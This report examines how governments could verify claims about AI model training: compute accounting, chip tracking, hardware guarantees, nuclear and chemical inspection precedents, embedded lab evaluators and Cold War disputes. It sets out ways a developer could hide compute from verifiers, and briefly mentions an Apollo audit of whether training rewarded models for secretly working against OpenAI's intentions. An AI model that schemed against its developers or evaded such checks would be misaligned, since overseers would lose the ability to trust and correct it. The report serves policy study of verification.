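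Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* to the long deadlines in an earlier version of the act. By the time the rules took effect, a developer could have trained several more models on untracked chips.

In July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add the act and two other bills on chip exports to their version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 4 December Congress had not yet passed the 2027 defence bill, and its final text was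 expected within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though the final wording may differ from Huizenga's.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI chip rental companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reported. Fleet Intelligence resembles the inventory software that the CSET researchers considered insecure, so it may work better against careless resellers than against determined smugglers.

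### Compute accounting

Knowing where the chips are is useful for a second purpose, which is to check whether a developer has declared all the work it did on them. The verifier counts the chips, multiplies by the hours, and subtracts the work the developer has declared:

unexplained compute = chips × hours − declared work

If the remainder is too small for the forbidden training run, the run did not happen on those chips. Here is an invented example for a data centre with 10,000 chips as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, over 90 days:

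| Item | Chip hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 2,160 hours) | 21.6 million |
| Declared training run | 9.0 million |
| Declared service to customers | 8.0 million |
| Declared experiments | 2.5 million |
| Maintenance and faults | 1.2 million |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.9 million |

DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 took 2.66 million chip hours, so a secret run of that size and efficiency would not fit into the remainder.

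The declarations could be false, so the verifier has to spot-check them by re-running random segments, as with a training transcript. If 300 segments all match, the verifier can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the declared work is false. That 1% could hide about 200,000 chip hours. Error in measuring the total adds more. If the verifier uses power meters to estimate how hard the chips were working, and the estimate could be off by 5%, that adds another 1.1 million hours, bringing the total to about 2.2 million. A run the size of V3's would still not quite fit.

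At a larger site with 100,000 chips, the same 5% error would amount to 10.8 million chip hours, enough to train V3 about four times.

A developer can also hide computation by overstating how long its declared work took. For example, it might say that the 9-million-hour training run used 35% of the chips' peak speed, as V3 did, when its engineers had secretly reached 42%. The run would then have taken only 7.5 million hours, leaving 1.5 million for something else. Re-running segments would not expose this, because the declared calculations are genuine. The verifier has to estimate how fast the work could have run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists that estimate as research still to be done.

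A developer could also hide computation by declaring the same work twice. Suppose it declares two experiments of a million chip hours each, and the first 60% of the calculations are the same in both. It could run that part once, copy the result, and have 600,000 chip hours left for undeclared work. Every segment would pass a re-run because the results are correct. The verifier could compare the hashes of each segment's starting point and data and count matching segments only once, but the developer could make trivial changes to the copies so that the hashes differ. Honest developers also repeat work, for example when they restart from the last checkpoint after a machine fails, so a verifier cannot treat every repetition as an attempt to cheat.

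Fine-tuning takes so little computing power that even perfect compute accounts would not settle most disputes about distillation. The 0.9 million unexplained hours in the example would be enough to repeat V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning 180 times. Compute accounting can support a claim such as "we trained no other model of this size", but not "we did not fine-tune on Claude's answers".

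Compute accounting covers only the chips the verifier knows about. This is a serious gap in China, where many of the chips were probably smuggled in. A registry of exported chips with regular location checks would help to fill the gap in future, because investigators could start by tracing any chip that went missing.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and colleagues, describes how states could combine these methods. The verifier has to establish that the developer made its declared models as it claims, that those models and their data have the required properties, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater would target whichever of these the verifier checks least well.

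Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Three use equipment:

- **Security features in the chips** would record what the chips do, for confidential analysis.
- **Network taps** would intercept the data passing between chips, so that a verifier could compare it with the declared work.
- **Analog sensors**, such as power meters, would measure the total for compute accounting, while a separate group of secured chips re-ran samples of the declared work.

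The remaining layers rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone. If each layer missed a violation half the time and the misses were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the misses might not be independent. A secret site full of unregistered chips, for example, would have no taps or sensors, and the chips' security features might be switched off.

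The proposal applies only to large-scale work, meaning thousands of leading chips for several months. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, on 2,048 chips, is at the edge of that definition, and R1's reinforcement learning, on a quarter as many, is well outside it. Baker and colleagues also say their methods might verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it, such as a promise to use no Claude text.

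Some of the technology is already common, but much of it does not exist yet or has not faced serious attack. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a state could get around the three equipment layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

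In a report commissioned by a British government research agency, Petrie and colleagues propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. This guarantee processor would see all data entering and leaving the AI chip, and could encrypt and sign it. They call the device a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

The processors could add up their results without revealing them. If an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, each of several thousand processors would count its own chip's work, and together they would sign a statement that the total was below the limit. The previous sections estimate that K3's pre-training took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Moonshot could have proved that it complied without publishing the actual figure.

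If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its keys. Owners could also choose a version that permanently disables the chip. The processors might have to install a firmware update about every three months, and would block the AI chip if they did not get one. The chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules, and whoever did so would have real power over the chip.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible and think companies could develop the main parts within years. But they expect early versions to compromise on security or support only simple rules, and they describe the path to adoption as hypothetical.

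A guarantee processor could not identify who wrote the training text. It would help most in verifying a developer's claim to have trained only on certain files, provided that all the developer's chips had one.

### Who holds the root key

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's maker. Anyone who holds Nvidia's root key could certify a private key not in any chip and use it to sign a false report. American officials would probably accept a report from Moonshot's Nvidia chips, but Chinese officials checking an American developer's denial would have to rely on a company subject to American law.

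Meituan says it used specialised chips for LongCat-2.0. If a Chinese company made them, the chips' signatures would persuade Washington only if Washington trusted that company.

In theory, both governments could vet an open chip design, then scan finished chips to confirm that the factory had followed it. Baker and colleagues include both steps in their research list. Leading chips would also have to use the new design, and replacing a country's existing chips would take years.

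Chips already sold are harder to deal with. A firmware update could add location checks to some of them, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. An American export rule also would not cover chips that China makes for itself. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, smuggled and Chinese-made chips account for nearly half of the compute available to Chinese developers. These chips most need checking, but their owners are the least likely to cooperate.

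A state with physical access to a chip and a good laboratory has more ways to extract the chip's key than a smuggler has. A verifier could detect a leaked key if it appeared in two places at once, but not if the thief used it carefully.

### The H20 and the fear of back doors

Chinese officials worry that Washington could use a chip's security features against its owner. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator met Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025) reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

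The accusation may have grown out of the American debate over tracking. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that, shortly before lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. But a chip can have parts that could support tracking without having a working tracker. The regulator's published remarks included no test or code showing that the H20 had one.

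Nvidia also has to prove that its chips contain no back door. It could publish its firmware and invite tests, but a suspicious government could always say that the back door was in a part nobody had examined.

The US has given China some grounds for suspicion. US authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report recounted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices were added to the shipments rather than designed into the chips, but a Chinese buyer may not find that reassuring. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

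Supporters of location checks reply that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region. The Center for AI Safety says the software would not show what models a chip was training or what data it was processing, and that companies like Nvidia already collect more invasive operational data from their customers. Huizenga's text also includes an instruction to the Commerce Department not to read it as requiring a kill switch, or a mechanism that stops chips working outside an approved area.

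These assurances are weaker than they look. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, but that does not rule one out. Newsroom America reported that Foster told MIT Technology Review he plans a stricter bill, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. That is close to what the Chinese regulator feared. Making the checks harder to evade gives Washington more control over chips in other countries, and buyers may then prefer non-American chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the same concern about trust in American technology.

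Both research proposals try to reduce this danger. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Neither safeguard would help a buyer much if he cannot confirm that his chip matches the published design.

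### Monitoring from outside the chip

The strongest answer to the problem of trust is to monitor the chip from outside, without modifying it. Network taps and power meters can work with chips that have no security features, and they don't depend on anybody's root key. A verifier could use them on Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or chips a company bought years ago.

The two sides could design and build the equipment together, then vet it before installing it. They could produce more devices than they need, and each side could pick some at random to take apart. As with training segments, a random sample of a few dozen would probably expose a hidden transmitter even if only one device in twenty had one. Building the devices jointly would give a Chinese company less reason to fear them and American officials less reason to doubt their readings.

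Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the data passing between thousands of chips that they did only the declared work, and power meters have the margins of error described above. The strongest taps would need new hardware next to the chip, and the two sides would need a small, jointly guarded computer cluster to analyse the results. A company might object that a tap on its network could expose its model's weights, so the analysis would have to be done on site and release only an agreed answer.

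Jointly built devices also require a willing government. Without Beijing's consent, Washington can make location checks a condition of selling Nvidia chips, but it cannot install a meter in a Chinese data centre. The Chip Security Act may therefore take effect well before any equipment that both sides trust is available, even though that equipment would provide better evidence in a dispute like the one over K3's chips.

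## Inspections and audits: arms-control practice and present AI audits

Governments have let outside inspectors into nuclear plants, missile bases and chemical factories, and some of the inspection methods used there could work in data centres. No treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to check how a company trained an AI model.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material into bombs. Each country declares its nuclear facilities and the uranium and plutonium they hold. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's books, then weigh and test a random sample of the material. They seal the containers they have measured and put cameras in the storerooms. On the next visit, they can check the seals instead of measuring the contents again.

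At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors work out how much is missing:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A plant that started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 40 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. A small difference is normal, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes.

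The IAEA's formal aim is the "timely detection" of the diversion of a "significant quantity", defined as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb. The time allowed depends on how fast a country could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

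This method is less accurate at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, the error can be as large as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore relies more on cameras, seals and the constant presence of inspectors at such plants. Compute accounting has the same weakness at large data centres.

Accounts also don't cover material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their activities and admit inspectors at short notice.

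Sometimes the material itself contradicts the declaration. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Part of any plutonium sample decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can tell when it was separated. The IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. They did not show how much was missing, and North Korea refused access to two waste sites that might have shown this. The trace of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's weights is similar evidence, because it comes from the finished product instead of the developer's records.

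### Counting missiles

Until 1987 the superpowers verified their nuclear arms agreements without entering each other's territory, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Under that year's INF Treaty, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the bases to check the list. They watched 2,692 missiles being destroyed and could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year.

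Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had made the banned SS-20. The factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so the inspectors could measure and X-ray large loads leaving the site. All these inspections ended in 2001, before Russia began the disputed tests of the 9M729.

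The START treaties limited missiles and warheads instead of banning them, so the two sides had to count them. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, every missile had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved one. Inspectors at a base picked a missile, and the host opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

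If one side had secretly put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, inspectors who picked ten missiles at random each year would have a 40% chance of finding a violation in the first year and a 92% chance within five years. Verifiers would use the same formula when sampling segments of a training run.

The method worked only while both governments cooperated. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them, and it suspended its participation in 2023.

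### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors routinely inspect chemical plants that members have declared, including plants in the United States and China.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it has 12 hours to do so. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in within 108 hours. While they wait, the inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site.

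Once inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. It may cover equipment, switch off computers, remove papers, or let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

That last rule would suit AI well. Moonshot could refuse to show its fine-tuning data to an American official but would then have to offer an alternative, such as running an agreed search program on the data in front of a neutral examiner.

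The time limits for challenge inspections would work badly for AI. A government has four and a half days to clean up a chemical laboratory, but traces of the chemicals may survive. A developer can delete a training file in minutes and may leave no trace, so a challenge inspection would be useful only if the developer had already committed to hashes of its files.

No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources, finding nothing, and receiving a demand for a similar inspection in return.

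### Effective verification

In 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told the US Senate that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the INF Treaty's measures would be adequate. Paul Nitze, another senior official, defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefits of the violation. Under this standard, verification could miss a few hidden missiles and still be effective, as long as they would not change the military balance.

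*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar standard for AI. It calls for warning signs that are "early and reliable", so that inspectors would probably catch a violation before it gave a country a meaningful advantage. Harack and colleagues leave the required level of certainty to the governments. They argue that if a perfect verification system covered 80% of a country's computing hardware, whether the other 20% mattered would depend on what the agreement was for.

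The standard is achievable for a large training run. DeepSeek took about 54 days to pre-train V3, so monthly inspections of its chips would probably have caught a forbidden run of that length before it finished.

Fine-tuning is far too quick for arms-control-style inspections. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took a few hours. Nobody has defined a "significant quantity" of distilled text, as nuclear inspectors have for nuclear material. Figures from Anthropic's own experiments could help an inspectorate set a threshold, but Anthropic has not published them.

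Inspectors might still deter distillation by finding it months later, if the penalty were large enough. Governments could bar the developer's model from their markets or deny the developer chips. They could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so the developer's rivals would not get their advantage back.

### What inspectors could count

The table compares what a verifier would want to check in AI training with what inspectors can count.

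| Item | Can inspectors count it? | Closest equivalent in arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number, at declared sites | Missiles with identification numbers |
| Data centres | Yes, although small ones are hard to find | Missile bases and silos |
| Electricity | Yes, within a margin of error | Flows of material through a nuclear plant |
| Training data | No, because anyone can copy or delete a file | Small biological samples |
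| Code and methods | No, because they can fit in an engineer's memory | Knowledge of how to make a weapon |
| Copied weights | No, because a copy fits on one or two hard drives | None |

The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would take up less than a gigabyte and fit on a memory card. Evidence of distillation is therefore easy to hide, which makes distillation more like biological weapons than missiles. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because, as Harack and colleagues explain, effective inspections would expose the trade secrets of the civilian biotechnology industry. Inspections of training data would also expose trade secrets.

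Inspecting chips would expose much less. Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that an inspector walking through a data centre would notice any secrets beyond the layout and equipment they had come to check. The main difficulty is that there are millions of AI chips. They recommend a thorough initial inspection, followed by random checks.

### How soon the methods could be ready

The three main studies of AI verification agree that counting comes first. One is a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper concludes that inspectors could start counting chips "almost immediately", following the model of START.

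Checking what the chips do is harder. Besides re-running logged work, inspectors could learn to recognise large training runs by their power use and network traffic, but a cheater might disguise those patterns. Making chips that can resist tampering by a government will take more research.

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would use the chips themselves to report their location and any unauthorised use.

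The paper describes a way to defeat each of the first five methods. For example, a country could bury a data centre, or put it inside a power plant to hide its electricity use. The researchers therefore recommend combining methods. They also say that estimating computation from energy use might catch only large violations, which would leave out most disputes over distillation.

Harack and colleagues, who give the most detailed timetable, judge that governments cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new security features inside the chips would take several years.

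These estimates apply to rules about computation, and they assume that governments want an agreement and pay for the preparations. According to the same report, showing that nobody has copied a dataset is extremely difficult. The report excludes promises about intentions because no outsider could observe a breach. DeepSeek's statement that it did not intentionally use OpenAI's data is a claim about intentions.

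### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

People can reveal things that leave no trace on a chip. An engineer who prepared K3's fine-tuning data would know whether it included Claude's replies and could tell a verifier where to look for them.

An insider can add a lot to inspections, as happened in Iraq. UN inspectors had suspected a biological weapons programme for years, but Iraq did not admit that it had filled weapons with biological agents until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. His defection also led Iraq to hand over a large collection of documents, which the inspectors could check.

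Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for people who report violations. They base this on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 three people exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The company paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

A Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by talking to a foreign government, and so might an American talking to the Chinese government. Regular interviews with all relevant staff would help, because an employer could not tell who had revealed something. But Harack and colleagues warn that a determined government could keep witnesses away from the interviewers or employ only people it trusts. Either would be easier with distillation, which needs few people.

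Anonymous testimony would also leave the public where Kratsios's "we have information" does, with nothing to check.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it, wherever the company is based. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of older models, such as the original DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

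The European Commission's template for the training-data summary covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites and users' data. It also covers whether the developer used AI-generated text, including text for distillation, and which models on the market produced it. A developer that trained on Claude's replies and released its model in Europe would therefore have to name Claude or make a false public statement to a regulator. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

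Under the template, developers report AI text that they generated or had somebody generate for them, so a developer that bought Claude transcripts from a reseller might list them as ordinary purchased data. Developers also write the summary themselves, and no inspector checks it against the training files before publication.

Developers must also keep more detailed documentation, covering the source of the data, the training time and the compute. The Commission can request it, but it is not public. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that, and K3's pre-training perhaps half. The developers of the models at the centre of the American accusations may therefore be exempt if their licences qualify as open-source, though the Commission can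 also designate smaller models as systemic.

The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself, including its source code. It has less leverage over a Chinese company with no European office, which might leave the European market rather than open its records.

### Evaluators inside American companies

Some American developers have let outside evaluators work in their offices, which the law does not require. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

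Anthropic's reason for using evaluators is close to the verifier's dilemma. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot publish. Anthropic instead shows them to the evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

For a first report, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025.

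METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to take its word for the conclusion.

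Redactions were less of a problem in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later report covered how Anthropic develops its models, which is worth more to a competitor. An audit of training data would probably lead to at least as many redactions as that report did.

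OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors may have access to source code, saved versions of models and training data, according to the company's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Apollo Research's work comes closest to an audit of a training claim. Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One question is whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for secretly working against the company's intentions. To answer it, Apollo will examine training data, saved versions of models and records of changes made during training. OpenAI says its training did not do this, a negative claim as hard to confirm as Moonshot's denial.

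Apollo's assessors cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI staff without the company's approval cannot have substantive conversations with Apollo unless the company is told.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

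These evaluators study safety, and none of OpenAI's four has announced work on whose outputs were used to train a model. They could still help check an accuser's claims. If Anthropic let METR examine its logs, METR could report whether they supported the attribution of 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and whether any of the replies came from Fable.

Beijing would have little reason to accept the answer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

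### An auditor acceptable to both governments

The United States and China have agreed on an inspection before. In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, which China denied. After weeks at sea, the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi and Chinese officials searched the containers with American technical advisers present and did not find the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise and said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

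The search could settle the matter because the question was narrow, both sides accepted the host, and the cargo was hard to remove unnoticed. An inspection of K3's training data would also address a narrow question and could have a host that both sides accept. But files could be removed unnoticed, because Moonshot has controlled them since before the accusation.

A company can also give a foreign government access to its secrets for years. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, England, examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment for British security officials. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by the officials supervised it. The examiners struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the equipment. A verifier would have similar trouble confirming that a training file was the one a developer had used. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its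 5G networks anyway, mainly because American sanctions had cut the company off from its chip suppliers. A Chinese AI company might therefore doubt that it would gain much from a similar arrangement.

A permanent inspectorate could follow the INF Treaty, under which each country inspected the other, or the IAEA and OPCW, which use international staff. The INF approach would not require a neutral auditor. It would put Chinese officials inside Anthropic and American officials inside Moonshot. Under the IAEA and OPCW approach, a government can reject individual inspectors. This approach is more plausible because the United States and China both belong to these organisations.

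States that accept inspectors can still limit what they do. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no samples leave the country for analysis. Congress later allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. China could similarly use its laws on state secrets and data exports to limit inspections.

A refusal to admit inspectors would also be hard to interpret. Harack and colleagues point out that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his personal security arrangements to his enemies. A developer with valuable training methods could have equally good reasons to keep inspectors out, whether or not it had distilled a rival's model.

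An inspectorate for AI training would therefore need an agreed rule to check, declarations of chips and training runs, and a right to visit undeclared sites. It would also need its own budget, so that no company could end an audit by withdrawing its support. For training data, Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre where a human assessor could step in when automated searches gave unclear results. The assessor would report only whether the developer had complied. In extreme cases, the assessor might have to live in isolation for years to keep what they had seen secret.

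Someone would also have to act on the findings. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto a punishment aimed at them. A published finding would still give other governments better evidence than the two sides' competing statements when they decide whether to buy a model or restrict its developer.

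## When an accusation could not be checked: two Cold War cases

In the early 1980s the United States made two accusations against the Soviet Union that the public could not check. It said that Soviet-backed forces were using poison in South-East Asia and that the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. Independent scientists found strong evidence against both claims. Washington softened only the nuclear testing charge, after American and Soviet scientists had jointly measured two explosions.

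### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, for use in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong people from the highlands of Laos, had described aircraft dropping a sticky yellow liquid that made people ill. The US government alleged that the attacks had killed more than 10,000 people. The Soviet government denied the charge.

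The physical evidence was mainly leaves and other objects with yellow spots. Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota found mycotoxins in samples the State Department sent. Independent scientists also obtained some samples, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, concluded that the spots were wild honeybee droppings.

Meselson gave his reasons in a debate that The Harvard Crimson printed as *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union?* (1983). The spots had the same size, colour and texture as bee droppings, and covered about as much ground as the droppings from a mass flight of bees. They were also full of pollen, mostly from plants that insects pollinate. According to the magazine Distillations, the grains were hollow because the giant Asian honeybee digests the protein inside and leaves the shell. To make the spots, a Soviet weapons maker would have had to gather pollen that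 bees had already eaten.

Schwartzstein, Meselson's opponent in the debate, objected that toxic substances don't come out of bees. This was a fair point, since the pollen explained the spots but not the toxins. But Meselson's team found that toxin levels on spotted leaves were not significantly higher than on other plants in the region. If so, the likelihood ratio of a positive toxin test is close to 1, and a positive result is almost no evidence of an attack. Meselson also suspected that the Minnesota laboratory had contaminated a sample.

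In 1984 Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee expert from Yale, were caught in a shower of bee droppings during fieldwork. It lasted five minutes and left about 200 spots per square metre on their clothes and Land Rover, according to the newspaper report *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*. An unnamed State Department official then conceded for the first time that bees might be part of the explanation.

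The witness reports were harder to assess. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues reported that some Hmong people identified the spots as *kemi*, their word for the alleged chemical agent, so a witness could honestly report an attack after seeing bee droppings. Many Hmong had lost relatives to disease and war. The bee explanation does not account for every death or rule out the use of another chemical. But Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues pointed out that investigators had produced no medically confirmed victim and no chemical munition, although Mirocha had put the number of deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan at 75,000 to 100,000.

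The United Nations sent a group of experts to investigate, but they could not visit the sites of the alleged attacks in Laos and Cambodia, so they interviewed refugees in Thailand instead. In 1982 they reported that they could not say the allegations were proven, but would not dismiss them.

The US government stood by its accusation. In January 1984 it declared that the Soviet Union was violating the international agreements on chemical and biological weapons, according to a document at the Reagan Library (1984). Scientific American's *Yellow Rain* (September 1985) argued that the yellow material was bee droppings. President Reagan repeated the government's finding that December and quoted it in a later directive, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian).

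One reason may be that a retraction could have reduced American credibility abroad. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* noted this risk and how much the State Department had staked on the charge. Ashton and colleagues also complained that government laboratories had still not published their studies.

The accusation also had defenders outside the government. A newspaper editorial, *Bee-Feces Theory Still Has No Sting*, argued that the attacks began to decline after the press publicised them, as one would expect if the Soviets had been caught. But reports would also decline if there had been no attacks and people had gradually stopped looking for yellow spots. The US government has never formally withdrawn the accusation.

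### Estimating the size of a nuclear test from abroad

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it for years, but both said they were observing it from 1976.

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. To estimate the size of Soviet tests, American scientists first calculated a magnitude from the height of the waves at many seismic stations. Magnitude is a logarithm, so waves ten times as high add one unit. The scientists then converted the magnitude into kilotons, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size.

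The US government classified its own constants, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. This formula then gives a logarithm of 2.8 for the yield, or about 630 kilotons, which is about four times the limit.

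The formula was wrong for Soviet tests because the rock was different. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of the fastest seismic waves, called P waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits them well. An explosion of the same size therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan.

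Most estimates put this difference, called the bias, at 0.35 to 0.45 magnitude units. The formula shows how much an uncorrected bias inflates the yield:

inflation = 10^(1.25 × bias)

In Evernden and Marsh's formula, magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield, so a magnitude bias of 0.35 inflates the yield estimate 2.7 times, and a bias of 0.45 inflates it 3.7 times. If magnitude rose by 0.75 instead, a bias of 0.35 would inflate the estimate 2.9 times, so the result does not depend much on the exact constant.

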